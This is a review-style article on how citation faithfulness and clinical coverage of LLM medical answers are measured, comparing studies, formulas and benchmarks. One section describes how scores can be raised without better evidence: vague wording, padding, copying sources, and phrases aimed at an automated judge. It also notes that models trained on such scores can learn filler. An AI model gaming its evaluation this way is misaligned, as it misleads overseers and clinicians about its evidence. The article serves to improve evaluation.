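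The models produced a valid quotation in 83% to 91% of runs. Most of the other runs had no quotation, and when the models quoted, over 96% of the quotations were exact. The researchers also had all three models judge whether each quotation justified its label, without showing them the abstract. The models accepted between 48% and 79% of the pairs, and no experts checked these verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate at labeling but had the lowest acceptance rates, 48% to 59%. Part of the reason may be that a single passage can easily show that a trial accepted one group of patients but not that it excluded another.

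An insufficient quotation may still be a useful sign that the answer is wrong. When Windisch and colleagues kept only the answers whose quotations a judge had accepted, Claude Opus 4.5's macro F1 rose from 0.78 to between 0.86 and 0.92, depending on the judge. The other two models' scores changed little. A clinic could have a person review the rejected answers. But the models in this study were choosing labels, which is much easier than writing clinical advice, so the benefit may not carry over.

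### Letting software copy the text

Software can copy the quotation exactly in place of the model. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) numbers the lines of a guideline and asks the model only for the numbers of the relevant lines. Software then prints those lines as the answer. Because the answer consists entirely of quotation, it cannot contain invented text or go beyond what it quotes.

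Answers are longer when the model selects quotations by line number. On 96 questions about acute care at a London hospital, gpt-oss-120b's line-number answers contained 94% of the words in the reference answers, compared with 83% when the model copied the text itself, but they averaged 109 words instead of 45. Three clinicians who co-wrote the study rated 62.5% of the line-number answers "just right" for completeness. They found no major omissions, but 29% of the answers had unnecessary material and 4% were irrelevant to the question. With long national guidelines, gpt-5-mini's selections averaged 441 words, which is a lot to read on a ward round. The doctor also has to work out how the lines apply to the patient.

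Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, describe a compromise for questions about patients' records. A model picks out the relevant sentences and writes a template, and software inserts the sentences into the template word for word. The system was entered in a competition with a 75-word limit, so a model often had to shorten the result, which was then no longer verbatim.

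The template can also introduce errors. In one of their examples, it presents the inserted sentences as the reasons for an emergency operation on a patient's aorta. One of these sentences is an exact copy of a note that his surgical wound is healing well, which cannot be a reason for the operation that caused the wound.

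## Turning verdicts into a score for an answer

Once a judge has ruled on every claim, an evaluator has to combine the verdicts into a score. There are several common ways to do this, and they can give very different scores for the same answer.

Suppose an answer contains ten claims, and eight of them have one citation each. One of the eight cited papers does not exist. The judge compares the other seven cited claims with their sources and finds full support for four, partial support for two and no support for one. No source contradicts its claim.

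| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation coverage | claims with a citation / all claims | 8/10 = 80% |
| Strict support, real sources only | fully supported claims / claims whose cited source exists | 4/7 = 57% |
| Strict support, all claims | fully supported claims / all claims | 4/10 = 40% |
| Lenient support, all claims | fully or partly supported claims / all claims | 6/10 = 60% |
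| Response-level support | answers with full support for every claim / all answers | 0/1 = 0% |
| "Not contradicted" | claims that their source does not contradict / claims whose cited source exists | 7/7 = 100% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these numbers. The 40% is probably the most useful to a doctor. It is the chance that the cited source fully supports a claim picked at random. The 57% leaves out the uncited claims and the invented paper, while the 80% counts the invented paper as a success. The certified claim rate from the Johns Hopkins study is a version of the 40% figure that also requires a verbatim quotation.

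Response-level support depends heavily on the length of the answer. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being fully supported, every claim will be fully supported in about 60% of ten-claim answers and 36% of twenty-claim answers.

The overall score also depends on how answers are combined. If a second answer has two claims, both fully supported, pooling the claims gives 6 out of 12, or 50%, but averaging the two answers' scores gives 70%. Pooling gives long answers more weight, while averaging by answer lets short, safe answers raise the overall score.

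### Citation recall and precision

Many later evaluations borrow two formulas from Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, which tested models on general-knowledge questions. The formulas treat each sentence as one claim:

- citation recall = sentences that their citations, taken together, fully support / all sentences
- citation precision = useful citations / all citations

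A citation is useful only if its sentence has full support and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence on its own and the sentence's other citations can support it without that citation.

Suppose the hemochromatosis sentence, which gives one disease rate for men and another for women, cites one page with the men's figure, one with the women's and one about diet. Together the pages support the sentence, so its recall is 1. Removing either of the first two would break the support, so both are useful. The diet page adds no support, so precision is 2 out of 3. SourceCheckup would also accept the sentence, because GPT-4 first splits it into two claims and each has a page that supports it.

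The formula does not penalize every redundant citation, because Gao and colleagues recognized that readers may want several sources for critical claims such as medical advice. But *ALiiCE* (2024) points out that if one page gives both figures and a second gives only the women's, the formula counts the second as irrelevant even though it is a reasonable source for half of the sentence.

In the ten-claim example, recall is 40%. Precision is 50% (4 of 8 citations) if the invented paper counts as a useless citation. The original experiments had no invented papers, because the models could cite only passages that the researchers supplied.

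### SourceCheckup

SourceCheckup was an early large test of medical citations. The 2024 preprint by Wu and colleagues covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The pipeline works as follows:

1. Download 400 pages each from Mayo Clinic (written for patients), UpToDate (written for doctors) and Reddit's r/AskDocs forum, and have GPT-4 write a question from each page.
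2. Ask each model for a short answer and a list of sources, with a second attempt if the first fails.
3. Have GPT-4 split the answer into statements.
4. Download the sources and extract their text, leaving out the roughly 1% that were too long for GPT-4 to read.
5. Have GPT-4 compare every statement with every source in the same answer. One supporting source is enough.

The researchers then calculated the shares of links that worked, statements that had support, and answers in which every statement had support. They collected the answers in January 2024.

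| Model | Working links | Statements with support | Answers with full support | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% | 6.2 |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% | 4.2 |
| Claude v2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% | 3.8 |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% | 3.3 |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% | 2.6 |

The unsupported statements from GPT-4 with search must have been concentrated in certain answers, because 54% of its answers had support for every statement. If each statement had an independent 69% chance of support, only about one six-statement answer in ten would have been fully supported. One reason for the concentration is that more than 20% of this model's answers had no sources. If those answers were as long as the others, they would account for about two-thirds of the unsupported statements, and roughly 87% of the statements in the remaining answers had support.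 The 69% therefore reflects two problems, missing sources and poor ones, which a developer would fix in different ways.

The share of fully supported answers also varied with the type of question. For GPT-4 with search, it was close to 80% on questions from Mayo Clinic pages and around 30% on questions from Reddit. Wu and colleagues suggest that a single page can often answer the Mayo Clinic questions, while the Reddit questions are more open-ended and need several sources. A benchmark built from reference pages probably overstates how well a system would do with real patients' questions.

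The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Across the models, the share of answers without full support ranged from 50% to 90%. Doctors checked samples of the verdicts in both versions. These models are now several generations old, so the results are useful mainly as a record of the method and the starting point.

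### Good citations for wrong answers

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, adapted recall and precision to biomedical questions. Their judge gives each comparison 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Recall still requires full support from a statement's citations taken together. Precision counts any citation that supports at least part of its statement, which avoids the problem with the women's figure. They combine the two:

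F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The ten-claim answer has a recall of 40%, a precision of 6 out of 8 (75%) and an F1 of 52%.

The researchers compared three ways of adding PubMed citations. In the first, the model reads retrieved abstracts and cites them as it answers. In the second, it answers from memory, and software then searches for papers that match each statement. The third, MedCite, keeps the citations from the first method and adds others by searching on each finished statement. The table shows GPT-4o's results on two sets of questions with known short answers, such as yes or no.

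| Method | Correct answers, BioASQ | Citation F1, BioASQ | Correct answers, PubMedQA | Citation F1, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite while answering | 92.6% | 52.5 | 75.6% | 56.3 |
| Answer from memory, then find citations | 87.7% | 80.3 | 50.6% | 79.0 |
| MedCite | 92.6% | 84.4 | 75.6% | 86.5 |

On PubMedQA, the first method got three-quarters of the answers right and the second only about half, but the second had a much higher citation score. Accuracy and citation scores also moved in opposite directions for Llama-3-8B, a small open model. Giving it documents to read raised its accuracy on BioASQ from 71% to 83% but lowered its citation recall from 59% to 49%, with software adding the citations afterward in both conditions. Wang and colleagues explain that a search can find support for a statement that has nothing to do with the question. They conclude that evaluators should assess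 an answer's citations only if the answer is correct.

MedCite's gain over the first method comes entirely from the citations, since the answers are the same. Better citations help a doctor who wants to check a statement, but they are not faithful in the sense of showing what the model relied on, because the search adds some of them after the model has finished writing.

The search method also affected citation recall, which was 78% when searching by exact keywords and 66% when searching by meaning. For a statement about chlorotoxin, the search by meaning returned a paper about a different toxin, calitoxin. A related paper may be useful background for writing an answer, but a citation for that statement has to be about chlorotoxin.

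### Systems that rank differently on different scores

TREC is a series of public competitions in text search, run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, by Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, describes a contest that drew 87 entries from 15 teams. In the main task, systems answered 30 health questions from the public in at most 250 words each, with up to three PubMed citations per sentence. Experts fully assessed 17 of the entries, including a baseline from the organizers.

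The organizers use "citation coverage" for the share of sentences with at least one supporting citation, a stricter meaning than the term has elsewhere in this article. The ten-claim example would score 40% on this measure. Their "citation support rate" is the share of all citations that support their sentence. Software also scored the entries, with Llama-3.3 as the judge. The table shows five of the entries.

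| Entry | Acceptable answers (experts) | Sentences with a supporting citation: experts / software | Citations that support: experts / software |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, Llama 70B | 100% | 88% / 99% | 79% / 98% |
| UAmsterdam, Llama 8B | 100% | 74% / 74% | 92% / 98% |
| hltcoe-rerank, GPT-5 | 100% | 75% / 97% | 70% / 94% |
| Organizers' baseline | 87% | 38% / 56% | 45% / 78% |
| uniud, run 1 | 97% | 33% / 76% | 29% / 77% |

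The ranking of the two Amsterdam entries depends on the score. The larger model supported more of its sentences, but a greater share of the smaller model's citations were good. Correctness and traceability differ widely in the last entry, where experts found 97% of the answers at least partly acceptable but only a third of the sentences had a supporting citation.

The software gave all 17 entries higher scores than the experts did. On average, it found a supporting citation for 84% of sentences, while the experts found one for 64%. It counted 89% of citations as supportive, while the experts counted 63%. Gupta and colleagues report that the two sets of scores broadly agree, but they have not yet published a detailed analysis. The software may still be useful for ranking entries, but its percentages are not a reliable estimate of the share of citations that an expert would accept.

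The experts judged that between 1% and 7% of each entry's citations contradicted the sentence they were attached to. In another run from the uniud team, only 23% of the citations supported their sentence, but 97% did not contradict it. A score based on the absence of contradictions would therefore have made one of the weakest systems look excellent.

In a second task, systems received finished sentences and had to find papers that supported or contradicted them. They were very poor at finding contradictions. The baseline had the highest precision in the expert assessment, at 8%.

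### Better documents, similar citations

Models often cite papers that don't support their sentences even when they are given the right papers, so poor search is probably not the main cause of weak citations. *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026) tested four models on 500 BioASQ questions, which they answered from PubMed abstracts and with citations to them. An entailment classifier checked each citation against its sentence. With three or five abstracts per question, only 27% to 41% of the citations passed, and the rate fell further as the number of abstracts rose to fifteen.

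Ma and colleagues then replaced the search results with the documents that BioASQ's experts had selected. The answers improved, but the citations did not improve substantially. They infer that much of the problem lies in how models assign citations while writing. MedCite's results with Llama-3-8B support this inference. With the experts' documents, the model's accuracy rose from 83% to 94% and its citation recall rose from 49% to 57%, but its citation precision stayed at 43%.

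The 27% to 41% range is hard to compare with results from the other studies because entailment classifiers tend to be strict. The comparison between search results and expert-selected documents is more informative because the same classifier judged both.

### Raising a score without better evidence

Every score in this section can rise although the evidence stays the same. Starting from the ten-claim answer, a developer could make these changes:

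| Change | Strict support, all claims |
|---|---|
| None | 4/10 = 40% |
| Make the two partly supported claims vaguer, until their sources cover them | 6/10 = 60% |
| Add ten obvious claims with good citations | 14/20 = 70% |
| Delete the six claims without full support | 4/4 = 100% |

Deleting a false claim helps the reader, but the deleted claims might also include a sensible warning to check kidney function. If a model makes no claims at all, its score depends on how the evaluator treats empty answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that, on general questions, a method called FAITH had a precision of 0.10 when answers without claims scored zero, and 0.78 when the researchers excluded them. The two figures imply that only about 13% of its answers contained any claims.

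Padding has the opposite effect. *Core* (2024) warns that a model can raise its score by stating facts that are obvious in the field or by repeating whatever is most likely to be true. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, removing irrelevant claims lowered the precision of methods that write long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general questions. Training a model on such a score makes the problem worse, because the model can learn to produce filler. The BioGen experts would have caught some of this padding, since they also counted unnecessary sentences, which made up 12% to 36% of the answers.

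Vague wording is harder to detect. Claude-opus-5's advice about aspirin failed because the quotation did not mention starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy. If the advice had left out the starting time, it would have passed, but the patient would have lost a detail she needs. None of the formulas above gives credit for being specific.

If a scoring rule accepts a claim whenever one source in the answer supports it, a model can raise its score by adding links. An evaluator can discourage this by also reporting precision or the share of links that support nothing. In the SourceCheckup preprint, that share was 4% for GPT-4 with search, so there was little sign of padding with links. However, a model can raise its precision by citing sources only for its safest sentences.

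A model can also get high citation scores by copying its sources. Gao and colleagues found that an answer that simply copied the top search result and cited that result got almost perfect citation scores. They caught this because the copied passage was unnaturally long. Copying only its first two sentences scored just as well on citations but left out much of the correct answer. Wu and colleagues make the same point about quoting known medical sources word for word, and recommend using support scores alongside other measures of quality.

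Finally, some wording might influence the judge directly. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes a test that adds phrases without factual content to summaries and measures how their scores change. One phrase asserts that the summary agrees with the document. An evaluator could run the same test on a sample of clinical claims before trusting a judge.

A higher score can reflect better citations, even when answers are selected by that score. Gao and colleagues had a model write four answers to each question and kept the one their judge scored highest for citation recall. On one dataset, recall rose from 74% to 85% while correctness stayed the same. Some of that rise could have come from picking answers the judge had scored wrongly, but human reviewers also found the citations better.

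An evaluator can expose most attempts to exploit these weaknesses by reporting the number of claims per answer, citation coverage, strict support over all claims and the share of useless citations. Detecting vague wording and omitted advice also requires a separate check of the answer's content.

### How often human authors misreport their sources

Medical authors also cite papers that do not support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 citations, mostly in journal articles. It estimates that 16.9% were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% had major errors. The rate has not improved since the 1980s.

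In one major error, an article stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, but cited sources that did not mention the condition. In a minor error, an article referred to 42 patients when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Some errors have serious consequences. He and colleagues mention a 1980 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that many later authors cited as evidence that opioids carried a low risk of addiction.

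The human rate also depends on the denominator. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put the total at 25.4%. Some of the studies it combined had counted references, although an article may cite the same reference several times. Adjusting for this in the newer analysis lowered the estimate from the original 28 studies to 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* makes a similar correction and reports 14.5% for original research articles. The apparent improvement since 2015 is therefore due to the method. Individual studies also vary so widely that a new one could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

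For a language model, the closest equivalent is strict support among claims with a real source. In the ten-claim example, three of the seven such claims (43%) fall short of strict support, compared with about 17% for human authors. One of the seven (14%) has no support, compared with a major-error rate of 8% for human authors. Citation coverage has no human figure for comparison, because none of the 46 studies looked for claims that lacked a needed citation.

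Even this comparison is approximate. Many of the studies count it as an error when an author cites a review instead of the original research, but a chatbot's claim would usually pass if the review supported it. The method of checking matters more. Human checkers accepted about 83% of the citations in medical articles, while Med-V1, which read only abstracts, accepted 54% of those in clinical guidelines. For a fair comparison, an evaluator would have to use the same judge for the model's citations and those written by people.

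## Clinical feature coverage compared with evidence traceability

Every score in the previous section assesses only the claims an answer makes, so an omission cannot lower it. Clinical feature coverage uses a list of points that a good answer should contain and measures the share that the answer mentions.

### Feature lists, rubrics and nuggets

The simplest method is a list of expected features for each question. Suppose a doctor asks whether to start an SGLT2 inhibitor for the man with heart failure, and a cardiologist lists five points that the answer should cover:

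1. The drug reduces hospital admissions for heart failure.
2. Check kidney function before the first dose.
3. Consider lowering his insulin dose, if he takes insulin, to avoid low blood sugar.
4. Watch for ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood.
5. Stop the drug a few days before surgery.

An answer that mentions four of the five clinical features on a checklist has a coverage of 80%. Software can measure coverage by searching for keywords, or a person or language model can read the answer and tick off the features it mentions.

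In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 realistic health conversations, physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion in a rubric has a positive or negative point value and is marked as met or not met by the answer. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Does the Citation Matter?*. Stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections earns 7 points, while recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one loses 8.

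rubric score = points for all criteria met / maximum possible points

If the positive criteria add up to 15 points, an answer that earns 12 of them scores 80%. If it also recommends the double dose, its score drops to 4 out of 15, or 27%. A rubric can penalize errors as well as omissions, but only errors that its writers anticipated.

An average can hide the fact that an answer picked up its points on minor matters. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, a set of 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each, therefore give no credit until an answer meets ten criteria:

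credit = max(0, criteria met − 9) / 21

An answer that meets nine criteria scores zero, and one that meets twenty scores 52%. The threshold comes from answers that physicians wrote for 285 of the cases, which met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. The physicians presumably knew more than they wrote down, so low coverage alone doesn't prove that an answer is poor.

The third method uses **nuggets**, short key facts taken from a reference answer. In BioACE, Gupta and colleagues used a language model to extract nuggets from the machine's answer too, then converted both sets into vectors and counted a match when two were similar enough. Nugget recall is the share of reference nuggets that have a match. It was 48%, 49% or 58%, depending on which of three models produced the vectors. The model that gave 58% was not the one whose ranking of systems agreed best with human labels.

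### The four combinations

None of these methods involves opening a cited source. Deleting every citation from an answer would usually leave its coverage unchanged. Some rubrics, including some in ClinConsensus, have a criterion for including a citation, but meeting it normally shows only that the answer names a source.

Coverage and traceability can therefore be high or low independently. The table shows four invented answers to the question about the man with heart failure:

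| Answer | Coverage | Traceability |
|---|---|---|
| Gives all five points, each with a link to a guideline passage that states it | High (5 of 5 points) | High (5 of 5 claims) |
| Gives the same five points without links | High (5 of 5 points) | Low (0 of 5 claims) |
| States only that dapagliflozin reduced admissions in DAPA-HF, with a link to the trial | Low (1 of 5 points) | High (1 of 1 claim) |
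| States that these drugs are popular and easy to take, without links | Low (0 of 5 points) | Low (0 of 2 claims) |

The second answer gives good advice, but the doctor would have to look it up. The third may be riskier, because its sources support everything it says and nothing alerts the doctor that a warning about ketoacidosis is missing.

Agnoli and colleagues measured both properties in Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above search results. In September 2026 they submitted 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries against HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, and a separate classifier compared each cited statement with its cited pages. The summaries earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but 21.6% for completeness, which covers key steps, caveats and warning signs. After correcting for the classifier's errors, the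 researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements. One summary included an instruction for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages contained that instruction.

A summary's accuracy had no relationship to how well its sources supported it. The classifier agreed with human coders on only 81 of 100 statements, and errors like these can hide a weak relationship. Even so, the result is a good reason not to substitute one score for the other.

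### Whether the scoring key has evidence behind it

A rubric's own criteria may also lack traceable sources. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, argues that HealthBench does not formally link its criteria to medical evidence, so it is unclear whether a "correct" answer matches an authoritative guideline.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, tested this on HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark that uses clinicians' chats. A language model searched guidelines for passages supporting the 985 clinical criteria. It found verbatim support for 881 of them (89%), nothing relevant for 67 and contradictions for 28. For the other nine, it found a guideline statement that evidence or consensus was lacking. Allowing for errors, the paper estimates that at least 86% of the criteria are supported.

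Most of these criteria therefore have a guideline behind them, although someone had to find it afterward. But the guidelines support the scoring key, and an answer can earn every point without giving the reader a source to check.

### The Provenance Gap study

Ahmed and colleagues tried to combine coverage and traceability in one number, the **Provenance Gap**, which is the difference between a system's coverage and its reliable traceability. They define it in their April 2026 study, which also includes the audit of PMIDs from five models.

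Of the 36 scenarios, 15 were about telling two similar diseases apart, 12 about how the diseases develop over time, and 9 about treatment. Each came with a list of expected features. GPT-4.1 wrote all the answers, under three conditions, or "arms":

- **Model alone:** GPT-4.1 received the scenario and a request for a detailed answer.
- **Guideline text:** It also received ten passages of about 500 characters each. These came from PubMed abstracts and from reference works such as GeneReviews, which covers genetic diseases.
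- **Knowledge graph:** Instead of passages, it received statements from the graph with their PMIDs and quality tiers. Some also had a time attached, such as the loss of walking between ages 9 and 13 in Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

The researchers measured coverage with software that searched each answer for the expected features. They measured traceability with the **Evidence Traceability Score (ETS)**:

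ETS = claims with a verifiable PMID / all claims

The formula for the gap is:

Provenance Gap = max(FC − ETS × r, 0)

Here FC is feature coverage and *r* is a coefficient for how reliable that arm's citations are. A smaller gap is supposed to be better. In one treatment scenario, the graph arm covered every expected feature and had PMIDs for 83% of its claims, so the gap was 1 − 0.83 × 0.97, or about 0.20.

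| Arm | Coverage (FC) | ETS | *r* | Provenance Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.743 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.743 |
| Guideline text | 0.688 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.688 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.717 | 0.372 | 0.97 | 0.366 |

For the first two arms, ETS is 0, so the gap equals the coverage. Putting the graph arm's averages into the formula gives 0.717 − 0.97 × 0.372 ≈ 0.356, slightly less than the reported 0.366. The reported figure is higher because Ahmed and colleagues calculate a gap for each scenario, replace negative gaps with zero, and then take the average. Two scenarios about Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy would have had gaps of about −0.28 and −0.06. Raising both to zero adds 0.34 / 36, or about 0.009, to the average, which is nearly all of the difference.

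Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the graph halves the gap without reducing coverage. The coverage scores are close, and their confidence intervals overlap. But the graph arm's answers were about 50% longer than the others (1,246 words, compared with 827 and 866), which gave them more room to mention features. The difference in coverage also varied by disease. The graph arm scored 0.07 higher than the model alone for myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton syndrome but 0.11 lower for the two muscular dystrophies. With 12 scenarios per pair of diseases, either difference could be due to chance.

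### A small gap can mean a worse answer

The graph arm produced examples of all four combinations, and its gaps rank them strangely:

| Scenario (graph arm) | Coverage | ETS | Provenance Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment, myasthenia gravis or Lambert-Eaton | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Diagnosis, myasthenia gravis or Lambert-Eaton | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Treatment, Duchenne or Becker | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
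| Cancer surveillance, Lambert-Eaton | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.43 |

One answer has a gap of zero, the best possible, but missed more than a third of the expected features. The answer on cancer surveillance covered less than half of its expected features and cited no PMIDs, yet its gap is much smaller than that of the diagnosis answer, which covered all of its features and cited some PMIDs. An answer that mentioned none of the expected features and cited nothing would also have a gap of zero.

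This flaw affects comparisons between arms. In another diagnosis scenario, the graph arm covered every feature and cited PMIDs for 32% of its claims, so its gap was 0.69. The model alone had a smaller gap, 0.60, even though it covered only 60% of the features and cited nothing. Likewise, the guideline-text arm has a smaller average gap than the model alone only because it covered less. Anyone using this metric should also report FC and ETS, and the gap adds little once those are reported.

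### Features and claims are different units

The formula subtracts the share of claims that are traceable from the share of expected features that are covered, but the traceable claims may not be the ones that cover those features. Suppose an answer covers all eight expected features and cites a good source for each, but also contains 24 background claims without citations. Its ETS is 8 out of 32, or 0.25, and its gap is 0.75, although every expected feature is traceable. Another answer that put all its citations on background claims could have a small gap while leaving every important point unsupported.

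A more direct measure would be the share of expected features that the answer covers without a supporting source. Someone would have to match features to claims, which is more work, but the numerator and denominator would then both count expected features. Coverage would still need a separate score, because an empty answer would also get a perfect score on this measure.

The coverage scores also contain errors, because the software looked for fixed strings of text. When the researchers checked the features it had marked as missing, they found that 70% were in the answers. One expected feature was "reading frame rule 90-95% accuracy", which refers to a genetic rule that helps distinguish Duchenne from Becker. The software marked it absent from an answer that described the rule as "fulfilled in ~90% of DMD cases". String matching can also credit a feature that the answer mentions but gets wrong.

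Correcting the missed features would raise the graph arm's coverage from 0.72 to roughly 0.91 and widen its gap from 0.37 to about 0.55, even though its answers and citations would be unchanged. The other arms would probably gain coverage too, so the order of the arms might stay the same, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the quality of the matching software.

### The reliability coefficient and what ETS counts

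Ahmed and colleagues assigned the values of *r* themselves. They gave the model alone 0.80 for its author-year references, but state in the same sentence that 88% of these point to the wrong paper, which would suggest a value closer to 0.12.

In this study, the choice of *r* makes no difference in the two comparison arms, because it multiplies an ETS of 0. In the graph arm, replacing 0.97 with 1 would lower the gap by only about 0.01. The choice would have mattered if the researchers had asked the model alone for PMIDs. In their audit, only 10% to 15% of the PMIDs that models wrote on request were relevant, so an *r* of 0.80 would have given them far too much credit.

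ETS also counts identifiers without testing whether the papers support the claims. In the separate audit of 200 cited claims from the graph arm, the cited paper's abstract entailed 53%. If that rate applied to all the arm's cited claims, about 20% of its claims (0.372 × 0.53) would have a PMID whose abstract establishes them. The full papers would probably support more, so the true figure lies between 20% and 37%. Replacing ETS × *r* with 20% would make the gap about 0.52.

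In another respect, ETS is too strict because it counts only one kind of source. In a sample of the graph arm's output printed in the paper, four of the seven citations name GeneReviews without a PMID. A doctor could look up GeneReviews, but those claims would count as untraceable under ETS.

### Why the comparison arms scored zero

The two comparison arms scored zero largely because of the design. Only the graph arm received PMIDs, along with an instruction to preserve the exact citation tags. The model-only arm had no instruction to cite anything. The guideline-text arm received passages without their identifiers and was asked to mention sources where possible, with phrases like "per GeneReviews", so its ETS would be zero even if the model followed that request perfectly.

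The experiment cannot establish the abstract's conclusion that "traceability requires graph structure, not just document access", because the graph arm differed from the guideline-text arm in at least four ways. It had a graph, identifiers, an instruction to keep them, and more evidence to draw on. Scenarios in the graph arm came with 181 statements on average, while the other arm had ten short passages. A fairer test would add a fourth arm with ordinary passages, a PMID on each one and the same instruction to keep it. MedCite already shows that a model can produce PubMed citations from ordinary PubMed abstracts without a graph.

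Elsewhere in the paper, Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to "the structured citation metadata in the graph", which is easier to defend. Supplying identifiers with the evidence probably explains most of the result. They also say they left the guideline-text arm untuned because they wanted a reasonable baseline, not the best possible competitor.

The graph arm's own ETS may be the most informative result. GPT-4.1 left 63% of its claims without a PMID, even though its input included PMIDs and it was instructed to preserve them. Average ETS was 0.58 for treatment scenarios but 0.19 for those that traced the course of a disease. Ahmed and colleagues explain that claims about timing often combine several statements from the graph, and that the model tends to drop the PMID tags when it turns those statements into a narrative.

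### Whether uncited claims are traceable

Ahmed and colleagues describe the low ETS as a lower bound on verifiability, because the system stores a list of all the evidence it gave the model for each question. They argue that a doctor can use this list to trace any claim, with or without a PMID, so the graph arm's true verifiability is 100%. They call the Provenance Gap a conservative proxy that software can calculate.

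The reply holds for some claims. If the model combines two cited facts into a conclusion about which disease is more likely, both facts are in the stored list, and a reader could find them with some effort. In the other two arms, as tested, the reader has no such list.

But the instructions for the graph arm also told the model that it could and should add its own clinical expertise, including important features missing from the graph, and mark these additions with phrases like "Clinically, ...". Such claims come from the model's memory, and the stored list may contain nothing about them. The paper's supplement reports that the graph contained about 60% of the expected features, while the answers covered 72%, and notes that the model can supply features the graph lacks. In the cancer surveillance scenario, the model wrote that it was filling gaps in the graph with expert consensus, and it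 cited no PMIDs.

Even when the list contains the evidence, the claim doesn't point to it, so the doctor has to search through 181 statements. Ahmed and colleagues could test their reply by checking how many of a random sample of uncited claims have support in the stored list. Their 200-claim audit covered only claims with PMIDs, so the 100% figure is an assumption for the other 63%.

### Attaching a source to each scoring criterion

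Another way to bring evidence into coverage is to attach a source to every point on the expected list. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, did this for 1,536 items in Chinese. Their benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, has three levels:

- **Guideline knowledge:** 319 multiple-choice questions about what a guideline recommends.
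- **Standardized scenarios:** 852 short cases that state the question and give the facts needed to answer it.
- **Real-world scenarios:** 365 laboratory reports from real patients, in which the model has to work out what the clinical problem is.

Physicians wrote 6,411 criteria. Each criterion that states a medical claim links to the exact passage that supports the claim and to a record of the source document, including its version. In an invented example, a criterion requires the answer to classify a patient's risk of liver scarring as high and links to the guideline passage that gives the cutoff for that category. The sources come from a fixed collection of about 40,000 documents.

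A software agent checked each link, and physicians reviewed its findings. They accepted a guideline citation only if the guideline fit the case in details such as the patient's age, the type of test, the units and the country. This tests adequacy as well as support, which few of the evaluations described so far do.

Zhao and colleagues call their main metric the Evidence Trace Score (ETS), but it has little in common with the ETS of Ahmed and colleagues. The Evidence Trace Score measures coverage as the share of rubric points that a model earns, with no points for any item in which the answer makes a listed safety-critical error. On the multiple-choice questions, ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 just by choosing the right options. They scored 0.292 to 0.658 on the standardized scenarios and 0.182 to 0.447 on the real-world ones.

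Clinical feature coverage, like other coverage scores, tends to rise with answer length. When the researchers asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers, the score rose by about 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. Adjusting for length did not change the ranking of the ten models on the real-world scenarios, although the adjustment relies on a rate measured in only two of them.

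The links make the scoring key traceable. A critic who disputes a lost point can read the passage behind it, and when a guideline changes, the benchmark's maintainers can find the criteria that depend on it. *DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) builds its key similarly from published case reports, with quotations for the findings a model should ask about when reconstructing a diagnosis.

The links do not make the model's answer traceable, because readers of the answer never see the key. An answer can earn most of the points without naming a source, and it can contain extra claims that no criterion covers. The automated grader receives the question, the answer and the rubric, but does not open the sources the answer cites.

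One group of criteria in the real-world scenarios, "evidence matching", comes closer to measuring traceability. To earn these points, an answer has to state the relevant rule and name a source for it. Physicians have already confirmed that the source in the answer key supports the rule, so an answer that names the same source has something like a verified citation, though to a whole document rather than a passage. The models earned an average of 16.5% of these points, compared with 36.6% for applying the evidence to the patient. Baichuan-M4, a medical model, scored highest of the ten on evidence matching (34.4%) and lowest on recommending what to do next (8.2%).

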